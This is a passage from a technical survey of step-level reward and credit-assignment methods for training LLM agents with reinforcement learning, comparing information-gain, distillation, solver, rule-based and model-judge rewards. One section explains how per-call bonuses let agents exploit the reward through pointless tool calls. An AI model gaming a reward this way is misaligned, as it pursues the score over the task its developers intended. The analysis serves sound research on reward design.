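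Tao and colleagues also tested the formula on one benchmark with the smaller model. GRPO scored 30.0. Adding simple differences in log-probability, as in IGPO, raised this to 32.4, and using the relative gap instead raised it to 35.5. The number of steps in the average mattered even more. The best setting scored 35.6, but averaging over the most steps scored 28.9, worse than GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

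The frozen model did not need to be a strong search agent. Replacing it with a copy taken 200 steps into training raised the score only from 35.6 to 36.1.

### Correcting a teacher's preferences

Li and colleagues use information gain to correct a different training signal. In on-policy distillation, a small student model attempts the tasks, and a larger teacher scores every token the student writes by

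$$D = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}}.$$

The student learns to write the tokens to which the teacher assigns higher probability. This gives feedback on every token without an outcome reward. But the teacher's score for a query depends only on the text before it, so the score does not reflect what the search returned.

In one example, a student model searched in Japanese for information about a Japanese art center and found the evidence it needed. The query scored −1.54 because its wording differed from what the teacher model favored, even though the teacher's own query found nothing useful. Across 300 trajectories, Li and colleagues found that the teacher's score minus the average had the opposite sign from the information gain in 43.7 percent of searches.

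They compute the gain from the teacher's probability of the gold answer:

$$g_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}, \qquad \Phi_t = \log\big(e^{\ell_t} + 0.001\big).$$

The small constant limits how much a change between two tiny probabilities can count. For each query token, the corrected training signal is

$$A = \frac{N q_t}{n_t}\,D + \frac{\alpha\, g_t}{m_t}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole attempt, $n_t$ the number in turn $t$, and $m_t$ the number in the tool call's name, arguments and query. The weight $q_t$ is the turn's share of the teacher's feedback. Other tokens receive only the first term.

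The first term corrects an imbalance caused by length. On average, the first search accounted for 51.1 percent of the information gained or lost in an attempt but only 18.0 percent of the tokens, while the final response took up 47.6 percent. The new weights are proportional to $1 + 0.1\tanh(|g_t|/\sigma_g)$, where $\sigma_g$ is the typical size of a gain in the batch. No turn can get more than 1.1 times the weight of another, so all turns get nearly equal weight. The second term rewards queries that turned out to be useful and penalizes those that did not.

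Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 46.0 percent with ordinary distillation to 49.4 percent for the 2-billion-parameter student, and from 53.3 to 55.0 percent for the 4-billion-parameter student. On one of these benchmarks, Li and colleagues added the corrections to the smaller student's training one at a time. Ordinary distillation scored 55.7 percent. Giving every turn equal weight raised the score to 58.3, adjusting the weights for information gain raised it to 60.0, and the full method reached 62.0. Equal weighting therefore provided 2.6 of the 6.3 points gained without using any information about the answer. Adjusting for information gain added 1.7 points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, so part of that increase may be chance.

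Like IG-Search, this method could discourage searching. Early in training, weak students often found misleading pages, so most gains were negative. When the second term was at full strength from the start, the average attempt shrank from 6.06 to 5.29 turns within 40 training steps. Increasing $\alpha$ gradually kept the average at 5.78. The calculations made each training step 11.6 percent slower.

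### Requests without a gold answer

If someone asks an agent to "book me a flight next week", the right result depends on details the person has not given yet. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward the agent for asking questions whose answers affect what it does next. The reward compares the probability of the agent's actual next action with and without the reply it received:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log\pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big].$$

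In this formula, $h_t$ is the transcript before the reply, $o_t$ is the reply, $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the tokens of the next action, and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder "No information found."

Suppose the agent asks about the departure airport, the person says Boston, and the agent then searches for flights from Boston. If the mean log-probability of that search is −0.3 with the reply and −1.5 with the placeholder, the question gets a reward of +1.2. The system only has to score an action the agent has already taken, so it doesn't need a gold answer or more interaction.

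Kong and colleagues relate the average reward to mutual information, a measure of how much two variables depend on each other. Their theorem compares the policy's behavior after a particular reply with its average behavior over all possible replies. In practice, the method replaces that average with a fixed placeholder and divides by the length of the action, so the reward only approximates the theoretical quantity.

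They also prove that an agent needs some minimum amount of this information to succeed. If a request has $M$ equally likely meanings and the agent must identify the right one with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected total must be at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta\log(M-1),$$

where $h(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$. With eight possible meanings and a 90 percent success rate, the minimum is about 1.56. But reaching the minimum does not guarantee success, because a reply can change the agent's next action without helping with the task. For example, the agent could ask whether the person would like a poem about the trip. A yes would make writing a poem much more likely, so the question would earn a high reward.

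The outcome reward is supposed to discourage such questions. InfoPO adds the information reward to the GRPO advantage with a weight proportional to

$$\sigma(-s/T),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group and $T$ is a constant. The weight is largest when all attempts have the same outcome. This gives the agent something to learn from when every attempt fails, but in that case the outcome reward cannot correct a useless question. Kong and colleagues report that high rewards were concentrated on steps relevant to the task.

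InfoPO outperformed GRPO-based methods by 14 to 16 percent across tasks that included clarifying a person's intent, coding collaboratively and using tools.

The methods differ in which model does the scoring, what text it scores, and what it compares the score with:

| Method | Scoring model | Text scored | Comparison point |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO | Current policy | Gold answer | The attempt before the turn |
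| IG-Search | Current policy | Gold answer | The same turn with random documents |
| TIPS | Teacher | Gold answer | The attempt before the turn |
| TRACE | Frozen starting policy | Gold answer | The attempt before the turn |
| Calibrated distillation | Teacher | Gold answer | The attempt before the turn |
| InfoPO | Current policy | Agent's next action | The same turn without the reply |

### What the probability of an answer misses

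The probability of the gold answer can differ from the agent's chance of success, because the checker may accept several wordings while the score may cover only one. Suppose the gold answer is "United States" and the agent finds a page that always writes "USA". The agent's chance of answering correctly may rise to nearly 1 while the probability of "United States" falls. IG-Search reduces this problem by averaging the scores of all listed answers, but it still misses valid wordings that the dataset does not list. Questions with several different correct answers cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues found a training example in which a search that led to a valid but unlisted answer scored −0.81.

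IGPO's stock thought can also make the reward for a useful step too low. For example, a question may ask which of two directors is younger. An agent that has found both birth dates can compare them to get the answer, but the scoring procedure inserts the answer before the agent can reason. If the policy can't make the comparison at once, the search that found the second date will receive too little reward.

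Averaging over tokens makes rewards hard to compare between questions. Suppose a search raises the probability of the first token of a name from 0.01 to 0.5, and the remaining tokens were already certain. The gain is 3.9 for a one-token name but 0.78 for a five-token name. Normalizing rewards within each question removes much of this difference. TRACE does not normalize its step rewards, but it uses relative gaps, which reduce the effect of scale.

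A more serious problem is that a necessary step may not immediately make the answer more likely. In the film example, finding the director's name raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 because the agent could then search for a biography. But a model that knows nothing about this director may assign the correct country the same probability as before, even once it has the name. The answer's current probability does not measure the step's value, which comes from what the agent can do next.

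In one successful IGPO attempt, the agent had to find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp, a German noblewoman. It searched for Augusta Marie, then for her parents, and finally for her mother's birth date. The first search was a sensible start, but it earned −0.39, while the next two earned +0.45 and +0.78. Wang and colleagues describe the first search as an error that the method was right to penalize. However, the three gains add up to +0.84, so before normalization IGPO would still give that search a positive return.

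Using later gains in this way protects necessary steps, but it also rewards useless steps that come before good ones. In one successful TRACE attempt, the agent opened two pages that did not contain the answer and then one that did. The one-step rewards were −1.03, −1.04 and +6.05. With TRACE's three-step average, the first two pages would get about +0.8 and +2.1. These rewards would be fair if the first two pages had helped the agent find the third, but the formula gives the same result either way.

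The rewards also depend on how the scoring model interprets the evidence. In a failed TRACE attempt, the agent had to count how many of three women had the surname Bush. It searched an incomplete page for "Bush", found no matches, and wrongly answered zero. The reward for that search was −4.05, so the frozen scoring model also became much less confident in the correct answer, two. A more careful model would have treated the missing name as weak evidence, and the same search could then have received a reward close to zero.

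Attempts with more total information gain tend to succeed more often. Tao and colleagues added up TRACE's one-step rewards in each of 830 attempts and found a correlation of 0.71 between the total and whether the agent answered correctly. For simple differences in log-probability, the correlation was 0.60. Each total depends only on the attempt's first and last scores, so these correlations do not show whether the rewards credit the right steps.

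Li and colleagues looked at single searches and found that the agent eventually answered correctly after 87.5 percent of first searches with a positive gain, but only 54.3 percent of later ones. Negative gains were more informative later in an attempt. The agent failed after 76.2 percent of first searches with a negative gain and 85.7 percent of later ones. But these figures still compare each gain with the final outcome, not with what the search itself contributed.

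All the methods except InfoPO also need a gold answer that is short enough to score. A software bug can have many correct fixes, spread over several files. The probability of one particular fix would depend mostly on details such as variable names, and it could fall when the agent finds a better solution. Tao and colleagues suggest measuring progress by the results of running the code instead. For questions without a known answer, Liang and colleagues suggest scoring the most common answer among the agent's attempts. But if most attempts make the same mistake, this would reward searches that support the wrong answer.

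## Rewards built for one kind of task: execution checks, retrieval scores and model judges

Many environments show how an attempt is going before it ends. A search returns documents that the system can compare with known evidence, a program passes some of its tests, and a household simulator outputs "Nothing happens" after a pointless action. Developers can turn these signals into step rewards with simple rules, or have a language model judge each step. These rewards need no reruns or trained value function, but they depend on what the designer counts as progress.

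### Comparing search results with known evidence

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, reward an agent for finding the documents it needs to answer a question. Each training question comes with $n$ reference documents. After search $t$, the system computes $c_i^t$, the highest similarity between reference document $i$ and any of the $k$ documents the search returned. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the words two texts share, with more weight on rare words. If $m_i$ is the best similarity from earlier searches, the reward is

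$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i^t - m_i,\,0) \;-\; \frac{\text{number of returned documents seen before}}{k}.$$

The first term is the gain, and the second is a penalty for repetition. In the film example, the reference documents might be a page that names the director and the director's biography. With three documents per search and invented similarities, the rewards are:

| Search | Similarity to film page | Similarity to biography | Gain | Repeated documents | Reward |
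|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 of 3 | +0.40 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1 of 3 | −0.23 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 of 3 | +0.25 |

The gains add up to 0.75, the average of the best similarities (0.7 and 0.8). Their total can't exceed 1, so the agent can't collect more by repeating a good search. But the penalty can be larger than the gain from finding a useful document. If a search returns the second of two reference documents along with two documents the agent has already seen, its reward is at most 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17.

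Besides questions and answers, the method needs sub-questions and reference search queries. Wang, Zheng and colleagues started from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several facts and come with sub-questions. GPT-4o filled in the sub-questions and their answers, and the system then derived search queries for each. The researchers kept only the queries that returned valid results from at least half of the search sources they tried, which left about 60,000. A separate reward at the end of each attempt measures how closely the wording of the agent's queries matches that of these reference queries.

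The table shows average F1 scores on four datasets of multi-step questions, using Qwen2.5 models trained with PPO.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25.4 | 40.9 |
| Answer and query wording | 30.2 | 41.9 |
| Answer and step rewards | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| All three | 38.0 | 46.0 |

The step rewards produced most of the improvement, and with them in place, rewarding the agent for copying the reference wording did not help. The value of the repetition penalty is less certain. For the smaller model, adding it to the answer reward and the gain raised the score only from 38.6 to 39.9. For the larger model, removing it from the full method lowered the score from 46.0 to 41.2, which is no better than having no step rewards.

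*A²Agent* (2026) uses a similar reward for agents that search a repository for the code they need to change. The agent earns a reward each time it finds a new correct location, so an attempt that finds some correct locations but gives a wrong final answer still provides a training signal.

### Checking actions against a solver or a test suite

For some tasks, an ordinary program can work out a good next action. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, use such solvers to score an agent's actions. Their method, VPR, gives the reward

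$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{the solver considers the action one of the best}\\ 0 & \text{the action is legal but not one of the best}\\ -1 & \text{the action is invalid.}\end{cases}$$

In Sokoban, the best actions are those that begin any of the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, the solver prioritizes cells that can hold only one digit, and wrong digits count as invalid. In Minesweeper, the solver uses the visible clues to calculate the probability of a mine under each cell.

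At every state, the agent writes four candidate responses. Each candidate's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the four, rescaled across the batch. The system carries out one of the highest-scoring candidates and repeats the process from the next state. The advantage leaves out later rewards because the solver already accounts for later steps.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved.

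| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| VPR | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Solver alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

The methods did not use equal amounts of computation, but VPR's lead is large. It is less clear that rewards are the best way to use a solver. The solver plays much better than the trained agent, so the agent could also learn by imitating it, but Yuan, Xu and colleagues did not test imitation.

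VPR depends heavily on accurate scores. Flipping the +1 and 0 scores on a random 20 percent of legal actions cut Sokoban success from 28.4 to 14.6 percent.

Most agent tasks have no exact solver, so another experiment used an expert language model instead. In the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash suggested actions at each state the agent reached. The agent's tool calls had to match the suggestions exactly, apart from formatting, while its messages only had to match in meaning. The success rate on new tasks was 46.4 percent for airlines and 55.3 percent for retail, compared with 34.8 and 43.4 percent for GRPO. The airline test had only 23 tasks.

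A more common check is to run a coding agent's program after each turn. *AgentConductor* (2026) bases the turn's reward on whether the code passes its tests and, if it fails, on the type of error. *Beyond Binary* (2026) runs each new version against the full test suite and gets a denser reward by counting partial success. If the reward were simply the change in the fraction of tests passed, an agent whose program went from passing four of ten tests to passing seven would earn +0.3.

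*COBALT* (2026) argues that training can treat each turn separately when an agent writes a complete new program at every turn. A bad version does no lasting damage because the next version can replace it. This argument does not apply to an agent that edits a large project over many turns. Replacing a flawed design may break several tests before the new one works, and a reward based only on the current turn would discourage the agent from starting the replacement.

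### Comparing shell commands by their structure

GiGPO compares actions from identical states, but agents that work with files on a command line rarely reach the same state twice. A³, the method in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026), instead groups attempts that ran similar commands at the same turn. To measure similarity, it parses each command into a tree that shows which programs the command runs and how it combines them. It then converts the trees to sequences and counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another, relative to the length of the longer sequence.

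The advantage for each step combines three parts, which the system first scales to similar sizes:

$$A = \tanh\big(A^{\text{attempt}} + w_1 A^{\text{turn}} + w_2 A^{\text{tree}}\big).$$

The first part compares an attempt's outcome with the median for the task. The second compares it with the average outcome of other attempts that ran similar commands. The third treats similar histories as the same state. It takes the average outcome after this kind of command, subtracts the average outcome from that state, and adds a discounted sum of the same differences for later steps.

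Suppose two of four attempts begin by searching the files for a keyword, and both succeed. The other two begin by printing a whole file, and one succeeds. For this first step alone, the tree part is 1.0 − 0.75 = +0.25 for the keyword search and 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 for printing the file. The turn part is zero for both keyword searches, because they led to the same outcome. It is +1 for the file-printing attempt that succeeded and −1 for the one that failed. Only the tree part credits the choice of command, because the turn part compares attempts that made the same kind of choice.

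Su and Wen trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on ShellOps, their own set of file tasks. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct results.

| Method | Text answers | File edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO, a relative of GRPO | 25.5 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| GiGPO | 24.0 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| A³ | 46.5 | 26.5 | 21.9 |

Computing the advantages took only 0.023 seconds per training step. But on a harder set of tasks, A³ scored 22.9 to 25.9 percent under three turn limits, no better than GiGPO's 25.7 to 27.1 percent. It beat GiGPO only when Su and Wen added a tool that chooses which files to show the agent at the start.

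The method is also sensitive to how many commands it compares at once. Across the full mix of benchmarks, accuracy on text answers was 44.5 percent with sequences of up to three commands, but 29.8 percent with sequences of up to two. With both command-based parts removed, it was 39.0 percent. Each group contained four attempts, so each attempt was compared with at most three others.

Similar commands can also have very different effects. A method that largely ignores file names barely distinguishes deleting a temporary file from deleting the project's source code.

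### Using the environment's replies

A simulator's text replies often show whether an action worked. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use these replies to strengthen or weaken the return that each step would otherwise receive. Their method, EFCA, replaces the return $R_t$ with

$$\tilde R_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(1 + \lambda(\alpha f_t + \beta h_t),\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\big)\,R_t.$$

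The immediate signal $f_t$ is +1 if the reply contains a success phrase such as "You pick up", −1 if it contains a failure phrase such as "Nothing happens", and 0 otherwise. The history signal $h_t$ is −1 if the last few replies were all failures, −0.5 if they included no success, and 0 otherwise.

With the best settings in the paper ($\lambda = 0.4$, $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 0.8$), the method multiplies the return by 1.6 for a successful action and by 0.4 for an isolated failure. After a run of failures, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.08, which the lower limit raises to 0.2 or 0.3. Like Norm-ITPO, the method cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones in an attempt that scores zero, because it multiplies the return.

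On ALFWorld, EFCA reached 95.3 percent success with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 92.0 percent for HGPO, a method related to GiGPO. Success fell to 91.4 percent without the immediate signal and 91.0 percent without the history signal, both below HGPO's score.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, EFCA reached 96.0 percent. The paper lists identical HGPO scores for both model sizes, so at least one set was probably copied incorrectly. On WebShop, EFCA had a lower success rate than GraphGPO with both models, although its purchases matched the requests slightly better on average. The scores for the competing methods come from earlier papers.

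### A bonus that rewards useless tool calls

EFCA's success phrases include those for opening or closing any object. If an agent opens and closes an irrelevant drawer and later completes the task, the return for both actions can be multiplied by 1.6. The return for a useful action stays the same if the reply matches no phrase.

A bonus for every successful tool call can do more damage. Suppose a search agent earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each search that runs without an error. Two attempts find the answer in three searches, while two others run 15 pointless searches and answer incorrectly.

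| Attempt | Bonus for every search | GRPO advantage | Bonus for the first search only | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 searches | 1.3 | −1 | 1.1 | +1 |
| Correct, 3 searches | 1.3 | −1 | 1.1 | +1 |
| Wrong, 15 searches | 1.5 | +1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Wrong, 15 searches | 1.5 | +1 | 0.1 | −1 |

With the unlimited bonus, training makes both correct attempts less likely. Giving the bonus only when the answer is correct would stop wrong attempts from outscoring correct ones, but a correct attempt with 15 searches would still earn 2.5, compared with 1.3 for one with three. Limiting the bonus to the first search prevents this, although the agent still has a small incentive to search when it already knows the answer. StepSearch and *A²Agent* reduce the problem by rewarding only new evidence.

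The bonus for executable actions in *SPA-RL* has the same weakness. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) also warns that combining step and outcome rewards can make training unstable and lead agents to exploit the reward.

### Language models as judges

A model judge can assess steps that are hard to score with a rule, such as a question to a customer. TARL, a 2025 method for multimodal agents that use tools, has a language model evaluate every turn during training. According to Zhang, TARL raised the pass rate on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, by more than 6 percent over strong baselines. TARL also added math problems to the training tasks, so the judge may not account for the whole improvement.

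Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, let the judge work with hindsight. After an attempt ends, a fixed language model reads the question, the full trajectory and the gold answer, then labels each search Good or Bad. With $r_t = 1$ for Good and 0 for Bad, the advantage is

$$A_t = \alpha\,\frac{r_t}{\sum_u r_u + \varepsilon} + (1-\alpha)\,A^{\text{GRPO}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.25.

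If the judge labels the film agent's three searches Good, Bad and Good, the first term's fractions are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. With a GRPO advantage of +1, the searches get 0.875, 0.75 and 0.875, so the bad search gets nearly as much credit as each good one. With a GRPO advantage of −1, they get −0.625, −0.75 and −0.625. The judge matters most when all attempts at a question score the same, because the GRPO advantage is then 0 and only the good searches get a positive value.

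The table shows exact-match accuracy, averaged over the same four question-answering datasets that *StepSearch* used.

| Judge | 3B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Same size as the agent | 34.3 | 38.4 |
| Same size, without the gold answer | not tested | 36.6 |
| 30B model | 36.5 | 37.7 |

Adding rewards from judges as small as the agent gave better results than using outcome rewards alone. Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that larger judges work better, but the 7-billion-parameter agent scored lower on average with the larger judge. The drop came entirely from Bamboogle, a dataset of only 125 questions. On the other three datasets, the average rose from 35.5 to 36.6 percent. Bamboogle also accounts for most of the apparent benefit of showing the judge the gold answer.

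Among the model judges tested on 20 trajectories, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human labels about 80 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them about as often as labels from reruns did. Copying the final outcome to every step was the least accurate method.

A judge's agreement with people does not prove that a step caused the result. Zhang points out that knowing the outcome does not help a judge distinguish luck from a real contribution. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the judge only to pick out a part of the trajectory that may have mattered, then determines the credit by rerunning from there.

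Judges can also be too weak for the task. In the *AgentRM* experiments, a small untrained model chose among attempts no better than chance. A checklist makes the job easier by replacing one broad judgment with several specific ones. For a request to buy black shoes for under $50, the checklist might include finding black shoes, checking the price and adding a pair to the basket.

*Web-Shepherd* (2025) introduced a process reward model for web navigation that uses such checklists. Its training data includes human-annotated instructions and expert trajectories. A common error was giving a low score to scrolling down a page just before the needed information appeared. The model also generated checklist items that were impossible to complete, such as using a filter that the website did not have.

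*CM2* (2026) has a language model write checklists from existing tool-use trajectories. Each item is a yes-or-no question about something observable, and a judge checks the items at every step. If the agent has not met all the strict requirements by the end of a conversational turn, the system stops the attempt. This saves computation, but it could stop an agent that was solving the problem differently from the original trajectory.

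### What the designer has to supply

None of these methods requires people to label every step of the agent's attempts, but they all rely on other material:

| Method | Material it relies on |
|---|---|
| StepSearch | Sub-questions, reference documents and search queries |
| VPR | A solver for each puzzle, or an expert model |
| A³ | Tasks with reference solutions and checkable results |
| EFCA | Lists of success and failure phrases |
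| TARL | Tool-use tasks and math problems |
| CriticSearch | Questions with gold answers |
| *Web-Shepherd* | Annotated instructions and expert trajectories |

If EFCA gives a strange reward, a developer can see which phrase caused it, whereas an error in a trained critic is much harder to trace. EFCA's rules also run quickly. A model judge needs extra memory and computation, but far less than rerunning the task from every step.

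The main drawback is that a rule may score a good solution too low if its designer did not expect it. StepSearch gives little credit for a page that contains the right fact but shares few words with the reference document. In Sokoban, VPR gives the same score, zero, to a harmless detour and to a legal push that traps a box in a corner and makes the puzzle impossible.

Most of these rules also have to be adapted to each environment. EFCA used different phrase lists for ALFWorld and WebShop, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes solver-based rewards as task-specific checks for controlled environments.

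Some of what an agent learns may still transfer to other tasks. Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained one model on math and the three puzzles, then tested it on tasks it had not seen. With VPR, it succeeded in 16.1 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 11.0 percent when the puzzles used outcome rewards. On WebShop, success stayed below 2 percent with either method.

The agents trained on airline and retail service also had mixed results on telecom support, which was new to them. VPR raised average success from 20.2 percent before training to 22.5 percent, while GRPO lowered it to 13.5 percent. But the share of tasks the agent solved in all three trials fell from 7.0 to 4.4 percent with VPR, and to zero with GRPO.

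## Turning step rewards into training updates

A step reward affects the agent only through the weight $\Psi_t$, which multiplies the gradient for that step's text. Developers have to decide whether this weight includes later rewards, whether to add the outcome reward before or after normalization, which steps to normalize over, and whether probability ratios and clipping apply to tokens or to whole responses. The same reward can make a response more or less likely depending on these choices.

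### The formulas of iStar and IGPO

iStar, the implicit-reward method of Liu and colleagues, normalizes outcome rewards over the attempts in a group and step rewards over all steps in the group. It then adds the two results:

$$\Psi_t = \hat A + \alpha\,\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\hat A$ is the usual group-relative advantage computed from the outcome, $r_t$ is the step reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1$.

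IGPO, the information-gain method of Wang and colleagues, also normalizes the two kinds of reward separately, but each turn then receives the sum of its own normalized reward and all later ones. They used no discount, so the weight for a search turn is

$$\Psi_t = \hat A + \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $T$ is the turn in which the agent answers. Apart from where the step rewards come from, the two weights differ only in this sum.

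Suppose two attempts at the same question both succeed, so $\hat A$ is zero. Attempt A makes three searches with information gains of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.9, and attempt B makes one search with a gain of 1.6. Each attempt's gains total 1.6, and the mean of the four gains is 0.8. The table shows the weights before division by the standard deviation, which would change their size but not their sign. The last column reverses IGPO's order by summing the gains before subtracting the mean of the sums.

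| Step | Gain | Own gain minus mean (iStar) | Subtract mean, then sum (IGPO) | Sum, then subtract mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first search | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.38 |
| A, second search | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.43 |
| A, third search | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.33 |
| B, only search | +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.38 |

The same gain gives A's first search a zero, negative or positive weight, depending on the order used. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the order in the last column. It computes each turn's discounted sum of future rewards, then normalizes these sums once over all turns of all attempts.

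### A step's own reward or the sum of later ones

Whether to include later rewards depends on what the reward measures. An exact change in value already accounts for the agent's later prospects, so the step's own reward is enough, and summing the later changes only adds noise. Implicit rewards are, in theory, also estimates of an advantage, which is a good reason for iStar not to sum them. Summing makes sense in IGPO because a necessary search may not make the answer more likely until a later search builds on it.

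*MICA* (2026), a method for emotional support conversations, combines both approaches. It normalizes immediate rewards over the whole group, because their distribution changes little from turn to turn, and normalizes sums of future rewards separately for each turn. It then mixes the two results.

Discounting the sum can also change what the agent learns. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which automatic checks decide whether a task is complete. They ran these checks after every turn and rewarded the change in the fraction passed. For example, if a task is to move one alarm and turn off two others, the agent gets a third of the available progress reward for moving the alarm and none for reading the list of alarms.

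Without a discount, the weights of two neighboring turns differ by the earlier turn's reward. With a discount, the agents made shorter attempts and solved fewer hard tasks. Ma and colleagues also gave the same progress rewards to GiGPO, the method that compares actions from identical states, and kept its default discount of 0.95. A 35-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 57.0 percent of the tasks in the standard test, compared with 75.0 percent when trained using GRPO with outcome rewards alone. They attribute GiGPO's poor result to the discount, which reduces a reward 40 turns away to 13 percent of its size.

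### Adding the outcome before or after normalization

Liu and colleagues tested whether to add step and outcome rewards before or after normalizing, using one training run for each method. On WebShop, the success rate was 76.6 percent with outcome rewards only, 81.3 percent when they added the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages, and 89.1 percent when they computed separate advantages and then added them. On VisualSokoban, the corresponding rates were 85.9, 88.3 and 93.0 percent. The WebShop gap may be overstated because the 89.1 percent came from a better-than-average run.

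One possible reason is that the two kinds of reward differ in scale. If outcome rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and step rewards have one of 0.05, adding them directly gives the step rewards a tenth of the outcome rewards' influence. Normalizing them separately gives both a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ then sets their relative weight. Another possible reason is that merging the step rewards into one score per attempt loses the information about which steps earned them.

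Ma and colleagues tested the second explanation more directly, training each method three times. One version added the final progress to the attempt's score and gave every turn the same advantage. The full method used the same score but added a separate advantage for each turn. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed in the standard test.

| Model | Outcome only (GRPO) | Progress in the attempt's score | With a separate turn advantage |
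|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| 9B | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| 35B | 75.0 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

The turn advantage added 2.2 to 6.1 points. With only three runs each, none of these differences is conclusive on its own, but the full method also scored higher with all three models on a harder test with unfamiliar apps. Measuring how much progress an attempt made helped little unless the update also accounted for when the agent made that progress.

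In IGPO, each turn keeps its own reward whether normalization is joint or separate. Joint normalization uses a single mean and standard deviation, calculated from information gains and outcome rewards together. Wang and colleagues compared joint with separate normalization, and gains in probability with gains in log-probability. The table shows average F1 scores on their seven question-answering datasets.

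| Version | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, joint normalization | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| Probability, separate normalization | 48.0 | 59.4 |
| Log-probability, separate normalization | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Separate normalization added only 0.4 points for one model and 0.7 for the other, although the paper's text gives 0.7 for both. Differences this small could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues did not try log-probability with joint normalization, because the two kinds of reward would then have very different scales.

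### A charge for every extra search

The penalty for attempt A in the first table follows from IGPO's formula. If $\ell_t$ is the log-probability score of the correct answer after turn $t$, the gains telescope, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\ell_{T-1}-\ell_{t-1}-(T-t)\,\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The difference between the two scores is the information gained from turn $t$ onward. The last term subtracts $\mu$ for each search in those turns. This subtracts 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from attempt A and 0.8 from attempt B, so their equal gains of 1.6 become −0.8 and +0.8.

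If the mean gain is negative, subtracting it raises the reward for every step, which favors longer attempts. Suppose one attempt makes three searches with gains of −0.2 each, and another makes a single search with a gain of −0.6. The mean is −0.3, so subtracting it leaves each search in the longer attempt with +0.1. These add up to +0.3 for its first search, while the only search in the shorter attempt gets −0.3. The bias could change direction during training, since Li and colleagues found that weak search agents had mostly negative gains at first.

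Here the mean gain in the group sets both the size and the sign of the penalty per search, so questions on which searching works unusually well get the largest penalty. A small penalty per search might otherwise be useful, because it discourages pointless searches.

Larger groups do not remove this bias. Subtracting a number from a sum of future rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the agent's response at that step cannot influence the number. The subtraction then shifts the weights of all possible responses equally, and the effects of these shifts cancel on average. With a large group, the mean in the last column of the first table meets this condition. The amount IGPO subtracts does not, because the agent's response affects how many searches follow.

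*SocialRL* (2026) analyzes the same order of operations when every attempt has the same number of turns. The charge at a given turn is then equal for all attempts. The remaining bias comes from estimating the mean from the same attempts, and it shrinks as the group grows.

*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) measures a related distortion in IGPO. The first search usually gains the most because the agent starts with no evidence. Comparing gains across all turns therefore overrates first searches and underrates later ones, regardless of their quality. Chen, Zong and colleagues instead compare each gain only with gains at the same turn number in other attempts. By their measure, this reduced the drift in average weight between turn positions from 1.03 to zero.

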